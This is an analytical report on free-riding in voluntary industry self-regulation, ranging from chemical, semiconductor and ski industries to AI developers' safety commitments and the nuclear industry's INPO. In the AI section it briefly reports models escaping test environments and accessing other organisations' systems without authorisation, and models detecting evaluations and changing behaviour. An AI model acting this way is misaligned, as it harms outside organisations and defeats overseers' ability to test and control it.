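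They also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Across the programme's 1,037 plants, that is still about 7 fewer accidents a year. At $26 million in property damage per accident, the saving is about $180 million a year. But matching can adjust only for recorded characteristics, so neither method establishes how large the effect was.

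Both findings could be true, because companies gain different things from preventing accidents and cutting pollution. A company that prevents an explosion avoids damage to its own plant and may pay less for insurance and legal claims. Barnett and King found that an average accident took about 1.4% off the share price of the company responsible, and a death took off a further 2.6%. But the government did not regulate some of the chemicals in the emissions reports, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

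The costs of preventing accidents and cutting emissions also differ. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety and reorganising the work, and employees will help because they are the ones at risk. Cutting emissions often means redesigning the production process or buying equipment to treat the waste.

Cutting unregulated emissions therefore looks like a contribution in the six-firm example, where contributing cost a firm more than it brought in. Preventing an accident may bring a company more than it costs, in which case the company needs no threat of punishment to do it.

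Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that companies needed a programme to do what was already in their interest because senior managers can neglect safety even when neglect is expensive. Responsible Care required plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to sign the annual report. At quarterly regional meetings, the heads of leading companies pressed those who had fallen behind. These measures could prompt an inattentive manager to fix a problem, but would be less useful with one who had worked out that fixing it would lose money.

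This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly. It would be more convincing if members had also cut emissions where doing so was cheap or profitable.

If members did become safer, investors may have been right to worry less, because an accident at a well-run plant is more likely to be bad luck than a sign of dangers elsewhere in the industry. The industry may therefore have earned part of its better reputation by having fewer accidents, even though its members' routine emissions did not justify it.

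### Why companies stayed

Responsible Care gained members during the 1990s, although companies outside it enjoyed the same protection from other companies' accidents. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry to compare two explanations. Companies might have belonged for a benefit that outsiders did not get, or to sustain a programme that was good for the whole industry. The data fitted the second explanation better.

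The largest chemical companies may have stayed for the same reason as the members of the stable group of four: each expected the others to give up if it left. Dow and DuPont had so much invested in chemicals that they would have suffered heavily if the programme had collapsed because they left. In Lenox's account, the free-riders outside the programme tended to be small or to make few chemicals.

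This explains the leaders' behaviour better than that of the dirty companies. King and Lenox suspect that many of the latter joined for a private benefit, the insurance that membership gave them. Perhaps companies stayed for different reasons, with a few large ones sustaining the programme and others using the badge of membership.

Customers may also have pressed companies to take part. Chemical companies sell much of their output to one another, and a large buyer can insist that its suppliers follow the codes. Barnett and King mention this possibility but say the only evidence for it is a few anecdotes. They regard what held the programme together as an open question.

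Whatever kept companies in the association did not make them cut their emissions. It was easier to stay and shirk, although a simple version of Olson's theory might predict that free-riding would lead members to leave.

### Expulsion and outside audits

Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with other programmes to see whether a real threat of expulsion would have kept poor performers away. As Lenox describes it, the study covered four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that did not attract dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the others did not.

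Expulsion may deter a poor performer from applying, because it would pay the cost of joining and then lose the badge. But four programmes are too few to show that the threat of expulsion explains the difference between them, and Lenox himself calls the explanation speculation. The textile programme was optional and appealed to suppliers that wanted to stand out, so it might have attracted cleaner firms anyway. An association whose members are mostly clean may also find it easier to expel the few that are not. The comparison also covers only which firms joined, not whether the threat of expulsion made them improve afterwards.

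The chemical association eventually became stricter. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King says the association at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that fell short. Barnett and King report that the new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

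King believes the changes helped. He cites a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which reported that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. King is hardly neutral, since he credits his own research with prompting the reforms. The article also came out in the year that the association made third-party certification mandatory, which was too early to show the effect of certification.

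In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the programme introduced certification. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

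This is disappointing for anyone who thinks outside audits were what the programme lacked, but it does not prove that audits were useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right, members had also already prevented many of the accidents that better management could prevent, leaving auditors less to add. Routine emissions are a harder test of certification, because passing an honest audit of them may require a company to spend money it would rather keep.

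## How have firms free-ridden or left in other industries?

Chemical companies could neglect Responsible Care and remain members. Firms in other industries have resigned from joint programmes, joined late or withheld information. Most of these programmes had little to do with safety, but their members were similarly tempted to free-ride.

### Leaving a research consortium

In 1987, fourteen American semiconductor companies that had been losing market share to Japanese competitors founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chipmaking technology. The US government paid just under half of its annual budget of about $200 million. Members could still do their own research.

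Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies, since a company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2% and one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Members also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months at a time. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that executives at smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

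LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris Corporation followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for more advanced chips to giving cash to equipment makers. Spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. SEMATECH made the change because American equipment makers had lost ground to Japanese competitors. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the nine largest makers of chip equipment in 1980 were all American, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese.

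The three companies withheld their dues and engineers, but they could still buy much of what SEMATECH helped to develop. SEMATECH had originally made equipment makers wait a year before selling machines developed with its help to non-members. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, shortly before LSI Logic and Micron announced they were leaving. Members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH also dropped a rule that reserved its inventions for members for two years.

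Given the timing, LSI Logic and Micron may have left because they no longer had to pay dues to get the equipment. But the timing fits their own explanation equally well, since SEMATECH was spending much more on equipment makers by then. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the companies that left may have been the ones that found SEMATECH's research least useful. If so, they were hardly free-riding, because a company that gains little from a consortium takes little from the other members when it stops paying. Any company that left but bought the new machines also gave business to the American equipment makers that SEMATECH wanted to strengthen.

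Irwin and Klenow did not measure what the three companies gained after they left. There is some evidence that outsiders in general benefited. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* cites a study by Horrigan in which non-members' share prices seemed to rise somewhat when SEMATECH announced technical results.

SEMATECH survived the departures. Flamm and Wang report that the remaining members kept funding it after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than companies had paid before. Some members thought membership was good value. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, while paying about $17 million a year.

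SEMATECH members had to give two years' notice before leaving, which let them bargain by threatening to leave. In 1998, Motorola was contributing $20 million a year and had 20 staff at the consortium. It gave notice that it would leave unless SEMATECH brought its research priorities closer to Motorola's interests, according to Tech Monitor. Such a threat can correct a consortium that has strayed from its purpose, but it can also let a large member divert the shared budget to its own projects.

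### Did the remaining members do less research?

A company could also stay in SEMATECH, pay its dues and cut its own research. Irwin and Klenow investigated whether members did this. They reasoned that members' total research spending should rise if they used the consortium to commit one another to spend more on research that also benefits competitors, and fall if they used it to share research that each would otherwise have done separately.

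Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen founders. After SEMATECH began, average spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among members, but from 7.4% to 11.3% among non-members. After adjusting for lasting differences between firms, the age of each firm and changes that affected the whole industry, they estimated that membership reduced a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of sales. The members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this came to about $300 million a year.

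If several companies each plan to test the same machine, they can save money by sharing one test, and none of them ends up worse informed. The reduction is therefore not evidence of free-riding, and Irwin and Klenow think sharing is the more likely explanation. They add that sharing requires a minimum contribution to prevent free-riding.

The $300 million figure is unreliable. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and that one estimate printed as a reduction of about one percentage point should have been close to zero. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added more firms and five more years of data and still found signs that members had spent somewhat less, but their estimates varied too much for them to be confident.

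### Leaving with rights over a common standard

A firm that leaves a consortium can make the remaining members pay if it owns something they have come to depend on. Computer memory manufacturers accused Rambus of doing this.

The Joint Electron Device Engineering Council (JEDEC) sets technical standards for memory chips. In the 1990s, any company in the industry could apply, pay annual dues, and then take part in committees and vote. Rambus, which designs memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers, joined in February 1992. Two years earlier, its founders had applied for a patent on a faster type of memory.

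A standard can make a patent much more valuable. Before a standards body chooses, several technologies may compete for a place in the standard. Afterwards, manufacturers design their products around the chosen technology and cannot easily switch. In this case, about 90% of production of the main type of computer memory followed the JEDEC standards.

In 1993, JEDEC approved a standard containing two technologies over which Rambus later claimed patent rights. In October 1995, JEDEC asked committee members which features they wanted in the next standard, and the options included two more technologies that Rambus would later claim. Rambus attended its last meeting that December and resigned in June 1996, with a letter warning that its licensing terms might not be consistent with those of standards bodies. JEDEC's committee adopted the new standard in 1998 with all four technologies. The next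 year, Rambus began telling manufacturers that they were infringing its patents and inviting them to negotiate licences.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, decided in 2006 that Rambus had deliberately misled JEDEC by withholding information about its patent interests, then collected royalties from companies that had adopted the standard. The Commission ordered Rambus to charge royalties of no more than 0.25% on memory made to the older standard and 0.5% on memory made to the newer one, and to charge nothing after three years.

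The Commission lost on appeal in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (D.C. Circuit, 2008). The judges objected that the Commission had not established what would have happened if Rambus had been open. The Commission thought JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or made Rambus promise reasonable licence fees, but it could not say which.

The Commission had accused Rambus of illegally gaining a monopoly. The judges were willing to assume that Rambus's silence had harmed competition if it had kept rival technologies out of the standard. But if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technologies anyway, the silence had only allowed the company to charge more. The judges held that a company with a lawful monopoly does not break this part of antitrust law merely by using deception to get a higher price. The Commission had not ruled out that JEDEC would have made the same choice, so it had not proved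 its case.

The judges also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. Under the written policy, members had to disclose relevant patents and pending applications, but the policy did not mention planned changes to applications. Both sides agreed that Rambus held no patent essential to any JEDEC standard when it attended its last meeting. Several former committee members testified that they had understood the policy to cover planned changes, but another said it did not. A different court had already criticized the policy for "a staggering lack of defining details".

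It is therefore unclear whether Rambus shirked, because the requirements of membership were unclear. The judges decided the case on harm to competition, so they did not clear the company of deception. But the ruling does show that members who feel cheated by a former member cannot count on antitrust law to help them. Clear disclosure rules would at least have made it easier to establish whether Rambus had broken a promise.

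### Joining late and doing little

In 1995, the US Department of Energy and representatives of the electricity industry set up Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped the programme would prevent a climate law. It ran until 2000 and had no way to punish a utility that signed up and then did nothing.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that utilities that joined near the start reduced their emissions significantly more than utilities that never joined, but late joiners did not. When early and late joiners were counted together, their reductions did not differ significantly from those of non-participants.

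The late joiners withheld emission cuts but could still present themselves as participants. Both they and the utilities that never joined stood to benefit if the programme delayed a climate law.

Early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators, were more visible and had closer ties to the trade association. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that organisations that adopt a practice late often do so because it has become respectable. They cite research on hospitals, where early adopters of a quality management system wanted to become more efficient and later ones mainly wanted to look legitimate.

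The early joiners had also invested more in environmental improvements than the late joiners, and had made some of these efforts before they entered the programme, so they might have reduced their emissions without it. The study is therefore better evidence of which utilities made an effort than of whether Climate Challenge caused them to. Its finding is about late joiners as a group, so a late joining date does not prove that a particular utility was free-riding.

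### Wearing the badge without doing the work

The US National Ski Areas Association launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000 to encourage resorts to save energy and protect the environment. In *Is Greener Whiter?*, Rivera and De Leon (2004) used a scorecard compiled by conservation groups to compare participants with other ski areas in the western United States during the programme's early years. According to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*, participants were more likely to score poorly.

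The programme had 177 member resorts at the time. Rivera and De Leon pointed out that it set no specific performance standards, had no outside oversight and did not penalise resorts that performed badly. A resort could therefore improve its reputation without improving its environmental performance beyond what the law already required. Any member that made a real effort had to share the credit with resorts that had not.

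Resorts may also have wanted to avoid tighter regulation. Many large western ski areas are on national forest land, and one proposed plan for the forest around Vail and Aspen would have stopped resorts there from expanding. In *Is greener whiter yet?*, Rivera (2011) asked whether Sustainable Slopes was a symbolic scheme that helped the industry resist stricter rules from the US Forest Service.

The 2004 study does not establish that joining made resorts worse. Resorts with poor records may have been keener to join, and a comparison at a single point in time cannot distinguish this adverse selection from moral hazard among members. The results also depend on what the conservation groups measured and how they weighted each item. Managers and campaigners might disagree, for example, about how to rate a resort that saved energy but planned new ski runs.

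Rivera and De Leon studied the programme again with Koerber in 2006, when it had been running for five years. The results were less damning than before. Participants scored higher than other ski areas on conserving natural resources but did no better overall, so membership still gave little reason to trust a ski area's performance.

These findings did not deter resorts. NSAA's own page, *Sustainable Slopes*, lists more than 200 ski areas that have signed on. The association gives them artwork to display and lets them apply for grants for environmental projects. The grants give a resort some reason to do environmental work, but it can display the artwork without doing any.

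### Taking information without giving any

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme lets companies and public agencies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, such as the internet address of a computer sending out malicious software. Participation is voluntary, and an organisation can receive these warnings without sending any.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2020 that only a limited number of participants were sharing indicators, and gave this as one reason the quality of the information had improved so little. In 2024, the inspector general reported that participation and the volume of shared indicators had both fallen sharply between 2020 and 2022.

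Participants that only received warnings benefited from what others sent while withholding whatever they knew about attacks on their own systems. But a low contribution rate does not show how many were free-riding. A small company may have no staff who can identify an attack, or may have found nothing new, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a large company that found something and kept quiet.

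### What is common and what is hard to see

In these cases, firms most often defected by remaining members and doing little. Dirty chemical companies did so under Responsible Care, as did many late joiners in Climate Challenge and probably some of the resorts in Sustainable Slopes. However, researchers could study these programmes because they had emissions figures or scorecards that did not depend on members' own accounts of their efforts. Other forms of defection may be just as common where nobody has comparable data.

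Departures are easy to count, but it is harder to tell whether they harmed the consortium. According to Nash, some companies reportedly resigned from the chemical association after it began pressing members that had fallen behind. If those companies had been doing nothing for safety, the association lost their dues, but membership may have become a more trustworthy sign of safety. The companies that left SEMATECH may not have harmed it much either, so neither case is clearly free-riding.

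Withholding information is the hardest form of defection to detect, because a silent firm may have nothing to report. The manufacturers found out about Rambus's patent claims because Rambus wanted royalties from them. A company that conceals a safety problem usually has no such reason to reveal it later, so the other members may learn of it only after an accident.

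## Have AI developers kept the safety commitments they made together?

AI developers have openly weakened some of their safety promises, but it is much harder to show that they have broken the ones they made together. That would take a promise specific enough to break and evidence of what the company did while the promise applied. Many of the promises are vague, and critics rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish, whereas critics of the chemical industry had compulsory emissions reports.

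### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share

The Forum seems to have kept its members. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same six belonged in May 2026. Some important competitors were outside it, including Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and no Chinese developer belonged.

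The Forum's entry criteria on funding and safety reviews can keep out a company with no safety programme, but they do not show how much a member contributes after it joins.

The members' clearest promise to one another is the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives examples of the three kinds of information the agreement covers: weaknesses, such as jailbreaks and ways of planting harmful material in a model's training data; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

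Members probably have a stronger incentive to share some kinds of this information than others. Suppose a company finds that someone is copying its model by sending it millions of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Warning the other members takes little effort, and they may return the favour. It can also be profitable, because a cheap copy of any member's model would compete with all of them.

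A developer has more to lose by reporting that its own unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Competitors would learn how advanced the model was, and officials might restrict it if they found out. Yet this may be the information other developers most need, since they could be about to train an equally capable model.

If this reasoning is right, the Forum's members could be exchanging many warnings about thieves while saying little about their own most dangerous results, and readers could not tell from its group-wide reports.

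### What sixteen companies promised the White House

In July 2023, the Forum's six members and Inflection AI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concerned product safety. Companies would try to make their models misbehave before releasing them (known as red-teaming) and would share information about risks with governments and one another. Two concerned security. Companies would protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run the model, and would encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other four were meant to earn public trust. Companies would help people identify AI-generated content, report what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change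 and cancer.

Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, they split the security of model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search engine, but did not count leaks or press reports.

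The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, or about 4 of the 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five together earned only about 8 of their 15 available points.

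These zeros are not evidence that eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves, and the companies had not promised to publish them. Some of the companies also developed few models themselves, so the commitment barely applied to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish what they had done. If a company released a model without reporting its limitations, the missing report could itself be a breach. For the other seven commitments, a low score mainly shows that the public had no way to check whether companies had complied.

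Even a missing report would not prove that a company broke its commitments, because they did not cover every model. In July 2023, they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this exempted a model even slightly weaker than the best one on the market. In September, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A critic would have to establish which test applied and whether the model met it.

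### Did Forum members do better?

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. Given the overall average, the other ten companies can have averaged at most about 47%. King and Lenox found the opposite pattern in Responsible Care.

The comparison makes the Forum look better than it should, because King and Lenox measured pollution while Wang and colleagues measured disclosure. Large AI developers have more staff to write safety reports and more models to write about. Four of the 30 indicators also concern information sharing, including two about a forum or similar mechanism for it. Belonging to the Forum may therefore have earned a company points directly, though this could explain only a small part of the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

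The study also cannot separate the effect of Forum membership from that of signing early, since all six members were among the first seven signatories. Like the early joiners of Climate Challenge, some of these companies may have promised things they were already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report their progress six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether the promises changed anything.

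The researchers stopped collecting evidence three months before the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, which might have improved their scores. The members signed it about 20 months after the first companies had promised the White House that they would share information. That delay shows how long a company could take to carry out a commitment that had no deadline.

The commitments were supposed to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep them, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

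A company that declined to comment had not necessarily withdrawn, and might have wanted to avoid a dispute with the new administration. But the companies had made their promises to a government that was about to leave office. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected less federal pressure on AI companies and a lower priority for safety. Her prediction fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which firms restrain themselves only while they expect that a law would otherwise be passed.

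### Promises that depend on competitors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company tests its models and what safeguards it requires, included a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

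In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help from another.

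Both companies face the same problem as the lone contributor in the six-firm example, and they would also lose customers by waiting. Whether Anthropic's safety research is valuable enough to justify continuing is a separate question, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is.

As in the six-firm example, a company may hold back from a reckless launch if it expects competitors to respond in kind. This works only if the competitors see the launch quickly and agree on what counts as reckless, and if the company cares how they respond. A developer that never promised any restraint, and that expects to lose the race if everyone is careful, may be glad to see the others relax their precautions.

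OpenAI's rule at least limits how far standards can fall. If every other company followed the same rule, each would stay somewhat safer than the competitor it was responding to. But the least careful company would still set the minimum, and it might not belong to the Forum or have signed any commitment.

Neither company defected merely by changing its policy. Each had written its policy for itself, and a company that openly revises a rule and then follows the new version has not broken it. But another developer that was willing to hold back because it expected Anthropic to pause now has less reason to hold back.

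The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, criticised such changes in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company received a grade above C+. The institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all members of the Forum, of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

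The grades depend on the institute's views about how much safety is enough, so a company could earn a poor grade while keeping every promise. The accusation that companies weakened their commitments is easier to check, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. Anthropic's changes support the accusation, because the company replaced a promise to pause with a weaker one.

### The White House accord

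On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. Two of the companies, Nvidia and xAI, were outside the Forum, but Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks on their most capable models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

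The agreement followed several incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

These incidents show that safeguards failed, but not that a company broke a promise to its competitors. To show that, a critic would need to know what precautions the company had promised and whether it skipped them. Disclosing an accident can help other developers avoid the same mistake, but companies would have a reason to conceal accidents if their competitors treated every disclosed accident as defection.

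The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but they have little reason to fear a federal law soon while the president opposes new safety rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a federal task force created on 4 October is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. A critical report might increase the pressure on the companies.

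At first, the accord had no timetable by which outsiders could judge whether a company was late. On 3 December, the companies met members of the task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Date | What the signatories said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
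| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a first board-committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these dates had passed by early December, so no company could have missed one. The commitment to hire an auditor will be the easiest to check, provided each company names its auditor. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company that holds it in March will have fallen short without strictly breaking a promise.

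It will be harder to judge the quality of the audits. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could say they had complied. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might narrow the difference. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

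Even a demanding auditor may have trouble assessing the models themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. He argues that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. Chemical plant inspectors do not face it with the equipment they examine, although managers might act differently during an inspection.

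Rost also uses a definition of accountability that helps show what the accord lacks. Someone must be able to observe the company's conduct, require the company to justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. The board committee can do all three, but it belongs to the company under review. Its members have no particular duty to protect the other signatories, though they may care about the company's reputation and legal risks. Competitors will not see the auditor's report unless the company shares it.

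### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Official accounts differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

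Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra states but does not explain Sakana AI's absence.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from both official lists. Of the eight large American companies in the table, only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all four arrangements.

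| Company | Forum member, May 2026 | 2023 commitments | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |

A company that stays out of one arrangement may have accepted similar duties in another, as Google and Meta did in the White House accord, or may object to the wording, so it is not necessarily free-riding. But having several arrangements makes it difficult for any group to punish a member, because a company that loses its standing in one can point to its membership in another.

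In the Paris call, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. An independent evaluator could test the shutdown promise by asking for a demonstration. That promise is less demanding for a company that publishes its model's weights, because the company does not control the copies that others have downloaded.

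Other promises are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing practices and arrangements, so a company that already allows a little outside testing could argue that it need not allow more. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this adds little in countries without such standards.

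Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. According to BetaKit, it is also unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments or how much they can achieve without the absent companies and countries.

The signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare companies and see which have published nothing. That would address part of Wang and colleagues' criticism of the 2023 commitments, although companies would still decide which findings were too sensitive to publish.

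The wording on serious incidents is weaker. The signatories make general commitments to share information and give early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of better reporting of such incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A developer could therefore keep a serious incident to itself, and even if its competitors found out, they would struggle to show that it had broken a commitment.

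## How did the US nuclear industry keep every operator committed?

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and none left in INPO's first thirty years. INPO can grade each plant, share the grade with the other chief executives and the industry's insurer, and press a company's directors to replace managers who ignore INPO. It cannot fine its members or order a plant to close.

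The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave the utilities a strong reason to police one another. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, recalled in 2010 testimony that companies cancelled nearly 100 nuclear plants that they had planned or begun to build (reprinted in Stoneturn Consultants, *From Three Mile Island to the Future*, 2011). Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), notes that the industry also wanted to escape stricter regulation.

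INPO membership was less voluntary than it looks. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, slides from a later talk, Ellis (2015) says INPO worked partly because an ultimatum made membership mandatory. He also credits a strong leader, W. S. Lee of the utility Duke Power.

### Five years without grades

INPO inspected every plant several times in its first five years, but some members ignored its findings. It then asked a group of senior executives, led by the former utility chairman Lee Sillin, to review its work. The group recommended harsher language in the reports, a formal assessment of the results and a numerical rating for each plant.

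INPO also stopped sending each report to the whole industry and gave it only to the utility concerned, though the other chief executives would still learn the grade. According to Ellis, restricting the reports made people at the plants more candid about their problems.

Inspections and universal membership do not seem to have been enough in these early years. But Ellis was describing his own organisation's success, and INPO was also gaining experience and hiring better inspectors at the time.

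### A plant review, step by step

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the best public description of an INPO review. As of 2010, INPO reviewed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of each team were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that review only and could not work for the utility under inspection.

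An INPO inspection team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watched operators deal with simulated problems in a replica control room and, where possible, observed the plant starting up or shutting down. INPO discouraged inspectors from working through a checklist, because a badly run plant can still meet every item on one. The team then took about a week to write its report and perhaps another to go over it with INPO's president.

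INPO briefed the utility's chief executive in person, with the plant's managers in the room. The plant had to reply with a plan for fixing each problem. If a lesson was useful elsewhere, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, another 40–50% got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4, which would be roughly seven to ten sites. According to the oil spill commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

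INPO's president revealed the plants' grades once a year in a private meeting with the chief executives of the 26 utilities. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others. A former head of nuclear operations at a large utility compared a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

The meeting made chief executives pay attention to their nuclear plants. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about a pair of its coal-fired units. He also said when INPO's chief executive called, "you call him back immediately".

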